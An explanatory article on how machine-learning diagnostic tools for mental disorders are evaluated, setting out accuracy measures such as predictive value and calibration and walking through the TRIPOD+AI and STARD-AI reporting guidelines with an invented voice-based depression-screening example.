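# Reporting standards and regulatory expectations for machine-learning diagnostic tools in mental health

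## What are these tools, and what does a reader need to know to judge one?

Machine-learning diagnostic tools in mental health are computer programs that use information about a person to estimate whether they have a mental disorder such as depression, autism or schizophrenia. Most are diagnostic prediction models, which are formulas or algorithms that combine several pieces of information to estimate the chance that a condition is present now. Researchers fit such a model to data from people whose diagnosis they already know, and the program then applies the patterns in that data to new people.

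Two sets of rules apply to these tools and the research on them. Reporting guidelines are consensus checklists of what a research paper must disclose. Medical-device law sets out what a manufacturer must show before selling a product for a medical purpose, and what it must monitor afterwards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this law in the United States, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have their own regimes. Under either set of rules, someone has to judge whether an accuracy figure is sound or misleadingly high. This is harder in psychiatry than in most of medicine because there is rarely a laboratory result to check the tool against.

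### What goes in and what comes out

Questionnaires are the simplest input. The review *Interaction of artificial intelligence, mental disorders, and diverse data modalities* describes a decision tree (a chain of yes/no splits) that Colledani and colleagues trained on the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), a nine-item form about depressive symptoms. The tree correctly predicted the diagnosis of major depressive disorder for 75% of people. The review also covers a model from Zhang and colleagues that uses MRI brain scans to separate patients with severe mental illness from healthy people.

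Other tools analyse behaviour. Speech programs measure pitch variability, speaking rate and pauses, and text programs detect first-person pronouns and negative emotion words, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*. Video programs track facial muscle or body movements. For autism, researchers record where a person looks during a social task, though direct clinical use of machine learning for such disorders is still limited, according to *Using explainable machine learning and eye-tracking*. Health records supply diagnosis codes, laboratory results and medication histories, and phones and wearables add continuous physiological and behavioural data, as *Federated foundation models for psychiatry* explains. The newest input is conversation. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing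 paper for the agency's advisory committee on digital health, notes growing demand for therapist-like chatbots, some of which offer diagnosis, with or without a clinician overseeing them.

Tools differ in their outputs as well as their inputs, and the form of an output limits what anyone can conclude from it. Some tools return a probability, while others apply a threshold to the probability and return only yes or no. The FDA also distinguishes aids for diagnosing autism in children, which give the clinician a statistical estimate of whether the child has the condition, from computerised attention tasks for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which measure things like impulsivity and inattention but do not identify whether ADHD is present. The model in *Multimodal behavioral phenotyping for depressive-spectrum classification and severity estimation* (Chen and Huang, 2026) uses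 the eye movements, faces and transcribed speech of 186 participants both to classify them as having no depression, subthreshold depression or major depressive disorder and to predict their score on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression severity.

A tool may also give no usable result. Slides from the company Kintsugi, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describe software that analyses 20 seconds of speech during a telehealth call and gives the clinician a cue to explore further. The slides cite an indeterminate rate of 35%, so about one person in three would get no usable answer. Any report of such a tool's accuracy should include its indeterminate rate.

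### What the answer is for

Screening means testing people whom nobody has identified as possibly ill, then examining those who test positive. An aid to diagnosis adds information for a clinician who already has a reason to consider the diagnosis and who makes the decision. A stand-alone diagnostic test would determine by itself whether a person has the condition. The FDA counts all three as "diagnostics", along with devices for monitoring patients.

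The same software could serve any of these purposes, but the harm from its errors would depend on the purpose. A false alarm in screening leads to a follow-up interview and some worry, while one from a stand-alone test may lead to a wrong label and unnecessary treatment. This is one reason regulators consider the intended use, the purpose a maker claims for its product, before they look at how the software works.

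A diagnostic model estimates whether a person has a condition now, while a prognostic model estimates what will happen later, such as whether someone at risk will develop psychosis. Predicting who will respond to a particular drug is a third task. Researchers test a diagnostic tool by comparing its answer with a diagnosis made at about the same time. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021), for example, included only studies in which the questionnaire and the interview took place within two weeks of each other. To test a prognostic tool, researchers have to wait and see whether the predicted outcome occurs. A claim that software "detects depression early" could refer to either diagnosis or prognosis, so it helps to know which is meant before looking at the numbers.

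### How clinicians diagnose a mental disorder

Clinicians diagnose most mental disorders by talking to the patient, and often to relatives, and comparing what they learn with written criteria. These criteria are in the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, and the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which has a companion manual for psychiatry, *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders*. For major depression, the DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, one of them low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or disrupt the person's life, and the clinician must rule out other explanations, such as a drug or a medical illness.

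Blood tests and brain scans are used in psychiatric diagnosis mainly to rule out other conditions. Guest, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*, conclude that no biological marker is validated for the routine diagnosis of broad psychiatric syndromes such as schizophrenia or major depression. The dementias are an exception, with established markers in spinal fluid. When a test does identify a cause, the patient tends to receive a different diagnosis. For example, some people who arrive with psychosis turn out to have an antibody against a receptor in the brain, and their diagnosis changes from a psychotic disorder to anti-NMDAR encephalitis. A committee of the American Psychiatric Association has proposed making biomarkers one of four parts of a future diagnostic manual (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026), but so far this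 is only a proposal.

A study of a new tool therefore has to compare it with some other method. The tool is called the index test, and the method whose diagnosis the study treats as correct is called the reference standard. In depression research, the reference standard is usually a questionnaire or a structured interview, and the two are very different.

The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire, scored without anyone asking follow-up questions about the answers. Respondents rate from 0 to 3 how often each of the nine DSM symptoms of depression has bothered them over the past two weeks, which gives a total between 0 and 27. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen.

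The SCID-5, or Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5, is a guide for a trained interviewer who knows the DSM-5 criteria. It takes between 30 minutes and three hours, depending on the version and the patient, according to Columbia University's psychiatry department. The interview is semi-structured. In a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* (2018), Levis and colleagues liken this format to a guided conversation, in which the interviewer asks standard questions but can add others and uses judgement to decide whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, a lay interviewer reads a script word for word. Researchers developed both formats because free-form clinical interviews had proved unreliable, according to *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses*.

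The choice between questionnaire and interview changes who counts as depressed. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies in which 9,242 people had completed both the PHQ-9 and the SCID, a diagnostic interview. The questionnaire's usual cut-off classed 24.6% of them as depressed, compared with 12.1% for the interview. Symptom questionnaires leave out parts of the diagnosis, such as how far the symptoms impair the person and whether a physical illness could explain them, and screening cut-offs are deliberately set low. Raising the cut-off to 14 brought the two averages close together, but the questionnaire's figure for an individual study could still be around 14 percentage points too high or too low. So when a paper reports that software "detects depression" but the reference standard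 is a PHQ-9 score, the software has reproduced a questionnaire result, which may be useful but shows less than agreement with a diagnosis would.

### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. Negeri and colleagues estimated both at 85% for the PHQ-9 at the usual cut-off when the reference standard was a semi-structured interview.

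A person with a positive result will want to know how likely they are to have the condition. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity and on how common the condition is among the people tested. Suppose 1,000 people use a tool whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. If 100 of them have the condition, the tool correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900, so only 31% of the 260 people with a positive result have the condition. If 500 of the 1,000 have it, the same tool's positive predictive value is 80%.

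| Results for 1,000 people | 10% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 100 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Missed | 20 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Correctly cleared | 720 | 400 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 97% | 80% |

In general, positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]. The negative predictive value in the last row is the share of cleared people who do not have the condition. When the condition is rare, this value can be high even if the tool detects no cases; at 10% prevalence, a tool that cleared everybody would reach 90%. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, would also be 90%.

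A tool's positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. In Spanish primary care centres, *Utility of the PHQ-9 to identify major depressive disorder in adult patients* reports a specificity of only 67% at the usual cut-off, but 88% of the people who screened positive were depressed. *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly* reports a higher specificity, 95%, but a positive predictive value of only 53%. Working back from the published figures, about 72% of the Spanish participants had major depression, compared with 6 or 7% of the Chinese participants. False positives also explain most of the gap that Levis and colleagues found between the share of people flagged (24.6%) and the share who were depressed (12.1%). A test with 85% sensitivity and specificity should flag about 23.5% of people in such a group.

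Indeterminate results also make a tool's accuracy harder to judge. A depression tool might give no answer for 35% of people and have 80% sensitivity among the rest. If depressed people are as likely as anyone else to get no answer, the tool flags 52% of the depressed people who use it. Whether a study counts or excludes people who got no answer can change the reported sensitivity more than refining the algorithm would.

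Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. In the Chinese study, a PHQ-9 cut-off of 5 caught every depressed person and cleared 76% of the others, whereas a cut-off of 15 caught 60% and cleared 98%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A tool's ability to rank people correctly in this way is called discrimination. The AUC is also a useful check on claims about group differences. Guest and colleagues point out that when patients and controls differ by half a standard deviation on a marker, conventionally called a medium effect, the AUC is only about 0.64, far too low to classify individuals. Even a high AUC does not ensure that positive results are reliable. In the Chinese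 study it was 0.97, but nearly half of the positive screens at the usual cut-off were false.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the condition occurs. Of 100 people given a 30% chance of having depression, about 30 should have it. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated, because halving every probability would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. A change of setting can also ruin calibration, just as it changes predictive values. Suppose a model built on a sample in which half the people have depression correctly gives someone in that sample an 80% chance of having it. For a person with the same characteristics in a population where 10% are depressed, the correct figure would be about 31%. A clinician who sees only the 80% has no way of noticing the error. Chen and Huang observe that earlier studies of digital depression detection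 offer limited assessment of calibration.

These measures mean little unless the reader knows whose data produced them. A model can fit the quirks of the data it was built on, so researchers hold some of the data back for testing. In cross-validation, a common form of internal validation, they divide the data into, say, five parts, build the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. External validation tests the finished model on people from a place, time or setting not represented in the data used to build it.

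The gap between the two is easy to overlook in an abstract. *Telepsychiatry and Artificial Intelligence* describes a speech model that reached 94.1% accuracy in internal cross-validation in a study of 270 people. That is decent evidence that the voices in that dataset carried a signal, but very little evidence of how the model would perform on patients in another hospital, with different microphones or another language. Separate papers do not necessarily provide that test, because they may use the same data. *Using Digital Phenotyping to Discriminate Unipolar Depression and Bipolar Disorder* reviewed 11 studies that used audio or video recordings to distinguish the two disorders from each other or from healthy controls, and seven of them used the same database. Even a cut-off score may not suit another population. The score that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 14 in the Spanish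 PHQ-9 study and 8 in the Chinese one.

### Reporting, bias and regulation

A reporting guideline, a risk-of-bias tool and a regulator's requirement can all apply to the same study, and people often confuse them. A reporting guideline lists what authors should disclose. Journals may require authors to follow it, but it has no legal force and sets no standard that the software must meet. A risk-of-bias tool helps a reviewer judge whether a study's design or analysis probably distorted its result. Negeri and colleagues, for example, followed the PRISMA guideline in reporting their review and used QUADAS-2, a risk-of-bias tool for diagnostic accuracy studies, to assess the studies they included. A regulator's requirement is binding on the maker. The FDA can demand clinical data, software testing and specific label warnings for a given type of device, and a maker that needs authorisation cannot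 lawfully sell without it. If a paper states that it compared patients who had well-established depression with healthy volunteers, it meets the reporting guideline on that point. A reviewer may still rate the study at high risk of bias, because leaving out doubtful cases tends to inflate accuracy, and a regulator may want a new study in the people for whom the product is intended.

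## What must a paper on a clinical prediction model report under TRIPOD+AI?

TRIPOD+AI is the reporting guideline for papers that develop a clinical prediction model or test how well one performs. It replaced TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline whose name stands for Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis. Both cover diagnostic and prognostic models in all areas of medicine, and neither has items specific to psychiatry.

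### From TRIPOD to TRIPOD+AI

Researchers wrote TRIPOD because papers on prediction models often left out information readers needed to judge or use the model. The checklist had 37 items: 25 for every study, six more for studies that developed a model and six for those that validated one. It was aimed mainly at regression models. A regression model is an equation, so a paper can print it and a reader can calculate a prediction by hand. Readers can't do that with a neural network, which they need software to run. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) adds that for some machine-learning models, it is unclear even which predictors they use.

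Since 2015, statisticians had also published methods for calculating how many participants a prediction study needs, and more journals and funders expected authors to say where their data and code were. Models had become quick to build, and in the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, researchers published at least 731 studies of prediction models for that disease.

Collins and Moons convened a steering group, which drew up 65 candidate items from older guidelines and the research literature. The group then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate each item anonymously, see the others' ratings, and rate again. The first round, in spring 2021, had 170 participants from 22 countries. The second, which ended in January 2022, had 200 participants from 27 countries, but 179 of the participants were in Europe or North America and only one was in Africa. An item needed 70% of respondents to rate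 it desirable or essential. Nine patients and members of the public discussed the draft in April 2022. At a final online meeting on 5 July 2022, 28 people voted on 17 items that were new, reworded or still in dispute.

The *BMJ* published TRIPOD+AI on 16 April 2024. The checklist has 27 numbered items, some divided into lettered parts, for a total of 52 subitems. Forty apply to every study, eight only to studies that develop a model, and four only to studies that evaluate one. The same list applies to regression and machine learning. Collins and colleagues say that authors should no longer use the 2015 checklist, but many still do. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, examined 3,967 open-access papers that cited either version. Among those from roughly the first seven months of 2025, 356 cited only the old guideline and 101 only the new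 one.

TRIPOD+AI also uses "evaluation" where most researchers write "validation", because calling a model "validated" suggests that its performance has been permanently established. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model's performance will vary because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. One good result therefore cannot show whether the model works somewhere else.

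### An example: depression from 30 seconds of speech

Suppose a team develops a model that flags depression from 30 seconds of speech, using recordings from one group of primary care practices. The team then tests it on 2,200 adults who telephoned a second group of practices about any health problem. This study and the sentences quoted from it below are invented, but researchers do study such tools. For example, *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a model that uses both the words and the sound of speech, and at least one author is affiliated with the company Ellipsis Health.

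### Title, abstract and purpose

The title should identify the study as developing or evaluating a prediction model, and name the target population and the outcome. "Artificial intelligence detects depression from the voice" names only the outcome. "Development and external validation of a model to detect current major depressive disorder from 30 seconds of speech in adults telephoning primary care" is clumsy, but it includes all three, and someone searching for studies for a systematic review will find it.

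Abstracts have their own checklist of 13 items. Authors should report the data source, setting and eligibility criteria; the number of participants and how many had the outcome; performance estimates with confidence intervals (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data); and a registration number. Someone who reads "94% accuracy" in an abstract can then check how many participants had depression.

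In the introduction, authors describe who would use the model, on whom, and for what decision. They also cite existing models and justify building another. "The model could support early detection of depression" is too vague, because it could describe a consumer app, a screening programme or a stand-alone diagnostic test, and each needs different evidence. "Nurses on primary care telephone lines would use the model to decide which adults to offer a diagnostic interview" is specific enough for readers to see whether the team tested the model on the right people. The authors should also describe known health inequalities in the target population, for instance, if people who speak a minority language are diagnosed later than others.

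### Data and participants

Authors must report where the data came from, when they were collected, why they are suitable and how well they represent the people for whom the model is intended. This matters most when a team reuses recordings that someone else made for another purpose. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 evaluations of voice models, nearly all for depression. Twenty-three used Chinese-language data, and only three used recordings made in natural conditions, such as telephone interviews or WhatsApp messages. A team that trained its model on laboratory recordings in Mandarin would have to explain why it expects the model to work for English speakers on the telephone.

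Authors must report the study setting, the number and location of centres, the eligibility criteria and any treatment participants were receiving. Readers can use the eligibility criteria to check whether the study inflated the model's accuracy by comparing obviously ill patients with healthy volunteers. Treatment matters because an antidepressant may change both a person's speech and whether they still meet the criteria for depression.

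Authors also describe how they cleaned the data and whether they cleaned it the same way for different social groups. In the speech study, cleaning would include trimming silences and filtering out background noise. If the filter rejected more recordings from people with older telephones, the team would have removed some of its poorer participants before the analysis began.

### Outcome and predictors

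The outcome is the condition that the model predicts, and three subitems concern how the researchers determined who had it. "We classified participants as depressed or not depressed" is too vague, because it could refer to a psychiatrist's diagnosis, a questionnaire score or a code in a medical record. An adequate version would be "Twelve trained interviewers, who had neither heard the recordings nor seen the model's output, diagnosed current major depressive disorder with the SCID-5 within seven days of the recording." The paper would also give the interviewers' qualifications and demographic characteristics, because the diagnosis depends on their judgement.

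This item would expose a common weakness in voice research, the use of a questionnaire score as the reference standard. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded studies whose only labels came from self-report questionnaires, which removed several widely cited benchmark datasets.

Blinding, or keeping the interviewers unaware of the recordings and the model's output, prevents the model from influencing the diagnosis it is tested against. An interviewer who knows that the software flagged someone may probe harder for symptoms and find them. A similar problem arises if a predictor is part of the outcome's definition. A model that uses answers about sleep and appetite will agree well with a diagnosis that counts sleep and appetite symptoms, but the agreement will be partly circular. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), a supplement in which Collins, Moons and colleagues explain each item,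 therefore suggests that some authors confirm that no predictor defined the outcome or stood in for it.

Authors should define every predictor well enough for others to measure it in the same way, and say how they chose the initial list. To repeat a study that used acoustic features, for example, another team would need to know which features were extracted, the sampling rate, the kind of telephone, and what the caller was talking about. Authors should also report when each predictor is measured, since a model meant for a patient's first call cannot rely on anything that staff learn later.

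### Sample size and missing data

Collins and colleagues allow a team to use whatever data it has, provided that it justifies the sample size. Papers often say something like "We used all available recordings", which doesn't tell the reader whether the sample was large enough. For the speech study, an adequate sentence about the evaluation would be: "To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, we needed 246 people with depression; expecting a prevalence of 12% and some unusable recordings, we recruited 2,200 people."

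The 246 comes from a standard formula for the precision of a proportion, n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the expected sensitivity (0.8) and d is the acceptable margin (0.05). At 12% prevalence, getting 246 cases requires 2,050 people with usable recordings. The team would need a separate calculation for the development data, and a careful team would check that 2,050 people are also enough to estimate calibration.

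Few voice studies have samples close to that size. The median sample in the review by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues was 118 people, and 35% of the evaluations had fewer than 100. If half of 118 people had depression, an observed sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

Authors must report how many values were missing for each predictor, how they handled the missing data, and whom they excluded and why. "We excluded poor-quality recordings" omits how many people were excluded and what they were like. They could instead write: "We could not analyse recordings from 150 of the 2,200 participants because of noise or too little speech. Of these, 30 (20%) had depression, compared with 246 (12%) of the other 2,050."

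That sentence changes how one reads the main result. If the model flags 197 of the 246 depressed people with usable recordings, its sensitivity is 80%. Including the 30 depressed people for whom it produced no result lowers that to 71% (197 of 276). Depressed people were more likely to have an unusable recording, perhaps because some of them spoke too little or too quietly, so the recordings were not missing at random.

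Teams that fill in missing values with estimates (imputation) should confirm that they did so separately for the training data and the test data. Otherwise, information from the test set leaks into the model, and the test overstates how well the model performs.

### Model building

Authors name the type of model, explain why they chose it and describe every step in building it, including how they tuned its settings. They also report how they divided the data between development and testing. If a study contains several recordings from one person, they should confirm that all of them went into either the development data or the test data.

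In speech research, for example, a team can turn recordings of 100 people into 1,000 examples by cutting each 30-second recording into ten three-second clips. If it then divides the clips at random, most speakers will have clips in both the training and test data. The model can score well by matching a speaker's voice to the diagnosis paired with it in training, without having learned anything about depression. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded 32 evaluations for this reason, nearly as many as the 37 they kept. They identified one of the 32 only after peer review prompted them to recheck how each study had split its data, which suggests that papers do not always make the split clear.

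### Class imbalance and fairness

When few participants have depression, a model can look accurate by predicting that no one has it. Some teams correct for this imbalance during training by duplicating cases, discarding people without the condition or generating artificial cases. These methods distort the predicted probabilities. A model trained on a sample in which half the people have depression will overstate the risk for callers from a population where 12% do. Authors should explain why they used such a method and how they recalibrated the model afterwards.

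Fairness has its own item, where authors describe any steps they took to keep the model from working worse for some groups, and why. Collins and colleagues also included fairness in 11 other subitems, from known inequalities in the introduction to limitations in the discussion. The 2015 guideline either lacked these points or left them implicit. In the speech study, the obvious groups are men and women, older and younger callers, and people with different accents or first languages. Including all of them in the data helps, but Collins and colleagues note that this alone does not guarantee fairness.

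The most informative fairness requirement is probably to report results by subgroup, with confidence intervals. These results can show that a model does well on average but badly for one group, or that the study was too small to tell. If a tenth of the 246 people with depression speak English as a second language, the sensitivity estimate for that group will be based on about 25 people, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. Finding "no significant difference between groups" in a sample that small does not show that the model is fair.

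### Performance measures and model output

Collins and colleagues expect authors to report at least discrimination and calibration, and to include a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the condition occurred. Voice researchers do not agree on how to report discrimination. Of the 37 evaluations that Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed, 16 reported an AUC, and five reported neither an AUC nor an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

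Calibration is easier to neglect because a good AUC seems sufficient. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, argue that it receives too little attention, given that a poorly calibrated model can mislead clinicians and harm patients. Readers can't check a bare statement that "the model was well calibrated". The speech team might instead write: "Predicted probabilities averaged 19%, whereas 12% of participants had depression; Figure 2 plots predicted against observed risk." This unflattering result is useful because a clinic would then know that the model overestimates risk and must be recalibrated before a nurse relies on the percentages.

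Authors also specify whether the model gives a probability or a yes-or-no answer and, for a yes-or-no answer, how they chose the threshold. Suppose the speech team tried several thresholds on the test data and reported the one that worked best. The reported sensitivity and specificity would then be too optimistic, because the threshold was tuned to chance features of that sample. The team could avoid this by fixing the threshold on the development data, but readers can tell whether it did only if the paper reports how the threshold was chosen.

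Under another item, the paper must report any differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. Such differences can greatly affect a model's performance. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found one evaluation that tested a voice model across both datasets and languages, and the model's performance fell substantially.

### Open science and patient involvement

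The open science section of the 2024 guideline covers funding, conflicts of interest, the study protocol, registration, data and code. Readers can use a protocol or registration dated before the analysis to check whether the team changed its outcome or tried many models and published the best. A team that had no protocol or did not register its study can still comply by saying so.

Authors should say where others can find the data and on what conditions, or explain why they cannot share the data. Voice recordings identify people, so authors who use them will often have a good reason not to share. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* warns against the phrase "Data available upon reasonable request" unless authors specify what makes a request reasonable.

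The code item covers all the code needed to reproduce the results, including the code used to clean the data. Collins and colleagues ask only that authors give details of its availability, so a paper can comply without sharing any code. Sounack and colleagues screened the papers with a language model, which they checked against 500 papers they had read themselves, and found that 12.2% shared code. In 2025, the share was 29.7% among papers that cited TRIPOD+AI and 11.8% among those that cited the old guideline, whose checklist had no explicit item on code. The new item may have encouraged sharing, but researchers who cite the newer guideline may also be more likely to share code anyway. Sounack and colleagues acknowledge that differences in study types and journals could explain part of the gap.

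Shared code does not always run, either. Of the 380 code repositories Sounack and colleagues examined, 38% listed the other software the code needs and 4% included tests. The *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (2026) describes an extension on this subject that the same group is now preparing.

TRIPOD+AI has a new item on patient and public involvement. Authors must describe how patients or the public helped to design, run or report the study, or state that nobody did. In the second survey round, 69% of respondents supported the item, one point below the threshold, but the steering group kept it for discussion at the final meeting. In the speech study, patients might have asked whether callers would know that software was analysing their voices for signs of depression.

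### Results and the full model

In the results, authors show how many people entered the study, how many dropped out at each stage and how many had the condition. They describe the participants and compare them with those in the development data. They also give the number of people and cases in each analysis, which can differ from the overall sample size after the data are divided and incomplete records removed. If they adjusted the model after testing it, they report the new version and how it performed.

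A paper must also provide the full model or explain how others can use it. For a regression model this means the equation, and for a neural network it means code, a software file or an online service that returns predictions. This requirement is separate from the analysis code discussed above, because a team could publish all of that code and still withhold the model.

"The model is available from the authors on request" is too vague for an outside researcher. The speech team could write: "The model is proprietary. Researchers can use a free online service to obtain predictions from version 2.1 for their own recordings, under a licence that lets them publish the results." The version number matters because a company may update its software, and a test of version 2.1 may not apply to version 3.

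### Limits and usability

Authors should discuss the study's limitations and how these affect the results. Their conclusions should not go beyond their findings. A team that has tested its model only once, in a single region, should not claim that the model is ready for national screening.

Under three subitems on practical use, authors explain what should happen when an input is missing or of poor quality, what users must do and how much expertise they need, and what research should come next. For the speech model, they would state what the nurse sees if the caller speaks for only 12 seconds or a television is on in the background. A model that performs well in a study where research staff asked people to repeat unclear recordings can fail in a busy practice where staff don't have time to do this.

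### What the guideline does not do

TRIPOD+AI does not require a minimum sensitivity, AUC or sample size. Collins and colleagues state that it does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model and that it is not a tool for appraising quality. For appraisal, they refer readers to PROBAST, a separate risk-of-bias tool, and its successor, PROBAST+AI. A team could test its speech model on 60 people, find that it performs little better than chance, and still comply with every item by reporting this in full, which would give readers the information they need to reject the model.

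TRIPOD+AI was written without large language models in mind, and a separate guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, now covers studies that use them. A study of a finished test's accuracy may fall under STARD-AI instead.

TRIPOD+AI does not bind anyone by itself. Collins and colleagues recommend that authors submit a completed checklist showing where each item appears, and they urge editors to enforce this. According to the EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD + AI statement* page, many journals require a completed checklist. Authors can easily overstate their compliance, though, so someone has to compare the checklist with the paper. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduced a scoring system that researchers can use to do this.

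Journal policy seems to make some difference to code sharing. Sounack and colleagues found that the four journals whose papers shared code most often all gave guidance on it, while 17 of the 71 journals with more than ten papers had no code sharing. But 12 of 28 papers in *npj Digital Medicine* shared no code, even though its editors reserve the right to reject a paper if important code is unavailable.

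### Commercial secrecy

Companies that sell diagnostic software may object that they cannot disclose everything because a competitor could copy a published model. The review *Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care* found that public evidence was especially scarce for algorithms with FDA approval or a CE mark (which shows that a product may be sold in the European Union). It also acknowledges a possible tension between transparency and protecting intellectual property.

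Collins and colleagues say that a company can comply without publishing its model. If it withholds the model for commercial reasons, the authors should say so clearly and report any conditions on which others can obtain predictions and test it. Most other items involve no trade secrets. The speech company could disclose its reference standard, sample size, unusable recordings and calibration plot without helping a competitor rebuild the software.

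Some of the same researchers have taken a stricter position. In *Predictive analytics in health care*, Van Calster, Wynants, Collins and colleagues call it unethical to hide algorithms for commercial exploitation, because nobody can then check whether they work as advertised. They want the algorithm behind every prediction to be public so that others can test it in new settings, track its performance over time and improve it.

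The guideline's compromise is more likely to win companies' cooperation, and access through an online service is enough to test a model's accuracy independently. But a paper can also comply by stating that the model is proprietary and that no access is provided. Every published figure on such a model's accuracy will come from the company or from people it has chosen.

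## Which guideline applies to accuracy studies, first clinical use and trials?

TRIPOD+AI covers how a team builds a prediction model and how well the model predicts. A clinic considering buying the hypothetical speech model from the previous section would also want to know how often the model's yes-or-no answer agrees with a diagnostic interview, what nurses do with that answer, and whether callers benefit. Each of these questions needs a different kind of study, with its own reporting guideline.

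| Study | What it can show | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Building or evaluating a prediction model | How well predictions match diagnoses | TRIPOD+AI (2024) |
| Diagnostic accuracy study | How often the tool agrees with a reference standard | STARD-AI (2025) |
| First use in live care | How clinicians use the tool and what goes wrong | DECIDE-AI (2022) |
| Protocol for a trial | What the researchers plan to do and measure | SPIRIT-AI (2020) |
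| Trial | Whether patients do better with the tool | CONSORT-AI (2020) |

Few mental health tools have been studied beyond the stages in the first two rows. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Mental Health* found that researchers usually evaluated their algorithms on existing clinical data and that few studies included a prospective clinical assessment.

### From STARD 2015 to STARD-AI

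The 2015 version of STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) has 30 items and applies to any study that compares a test with a reference standard, whether the test is a blood test, a questionnaire or a computer program. More than 300 journals endorse it, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*.

STARD 2015 has no items about training data, which a test such as a blood test does not have. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021) lists the problems this caused. Study authors often did not make clear how they had prepared their data or whether they had used an external dataset, and they used the word "validation" in different senses.

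The same group had begun in early 2020 with a literature review, a survey of 80 experts that produced more than 2,500 responses, and a focus group of patients and members of the public. In the Delphi survey that followed, an item went forward to the final meeting if at least 75% of participants rated it important or very important. More than 240 people took part in the Delphi process. The group hoped to finish in the third quarter of 2021, but *Nature Medicine* did not publish *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) until 15 September 2025.

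Because of the delay, some papers cite STARD-AI before its final version existed. For example, the brain-tumour study *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma* reports choosing STARD-AI after a check of the EQUATOR website in January 2022, but the final checklist did not appear until September 2025. A claim of STARD-AI compliance in any paper written before then is little evidence that the paper meets the published standard.

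The final checklist has 40 numbered items, or 48 counting the lettered parts separately. Sounderajah and colleagues describe 18 of these as new or modified. Fourteen are new, and four extend items from 2015.

### What STARD-AI adds

Three of the four extended items concern the title or abstract, the introduction and the eligibility criteria. Authors should identify the study as an AI-centred diagnostic accuracy study and state the test's intended use, whether it is new or established, and where it fits in the workflow. For the speech model, the description of its place in the workflow might be "The nurse sees the result before deciding whether to offer a diagnostic interview." A new item covers who the user is and how much expertise they need.

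Eligibility criteria now apply to data as well as people. For example, the speech team might include English-speaking adults and exclude recordings with less than 20 seconds of speech.

Several new items deal with the dataset:

- Authors report whether the data came from routine care, from collection for the study or from an open repository.
- They name the recording devices and give the software's version number.
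- They describe how they acquired and processed the data in enough detail for others to repeat it.
- They explain who annotated the data, how experienced those people were, and whether they did it during clinical care or afterwards.

In psychiatry, the annotation is often the diagnosis itself, so readers can use these details to judge the reference standard.

Authors also give the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and the fourth extended item covers the characteristics of the people in each. If they tested the model on an independent dataset, they assess how that dataset differs from the others. They should also say whether the condition is distributed in their data as it would be among the intended users. For example, if they studied equal numbers of depressed and healthy people, they would have to state that primary care populations do not have this balance.

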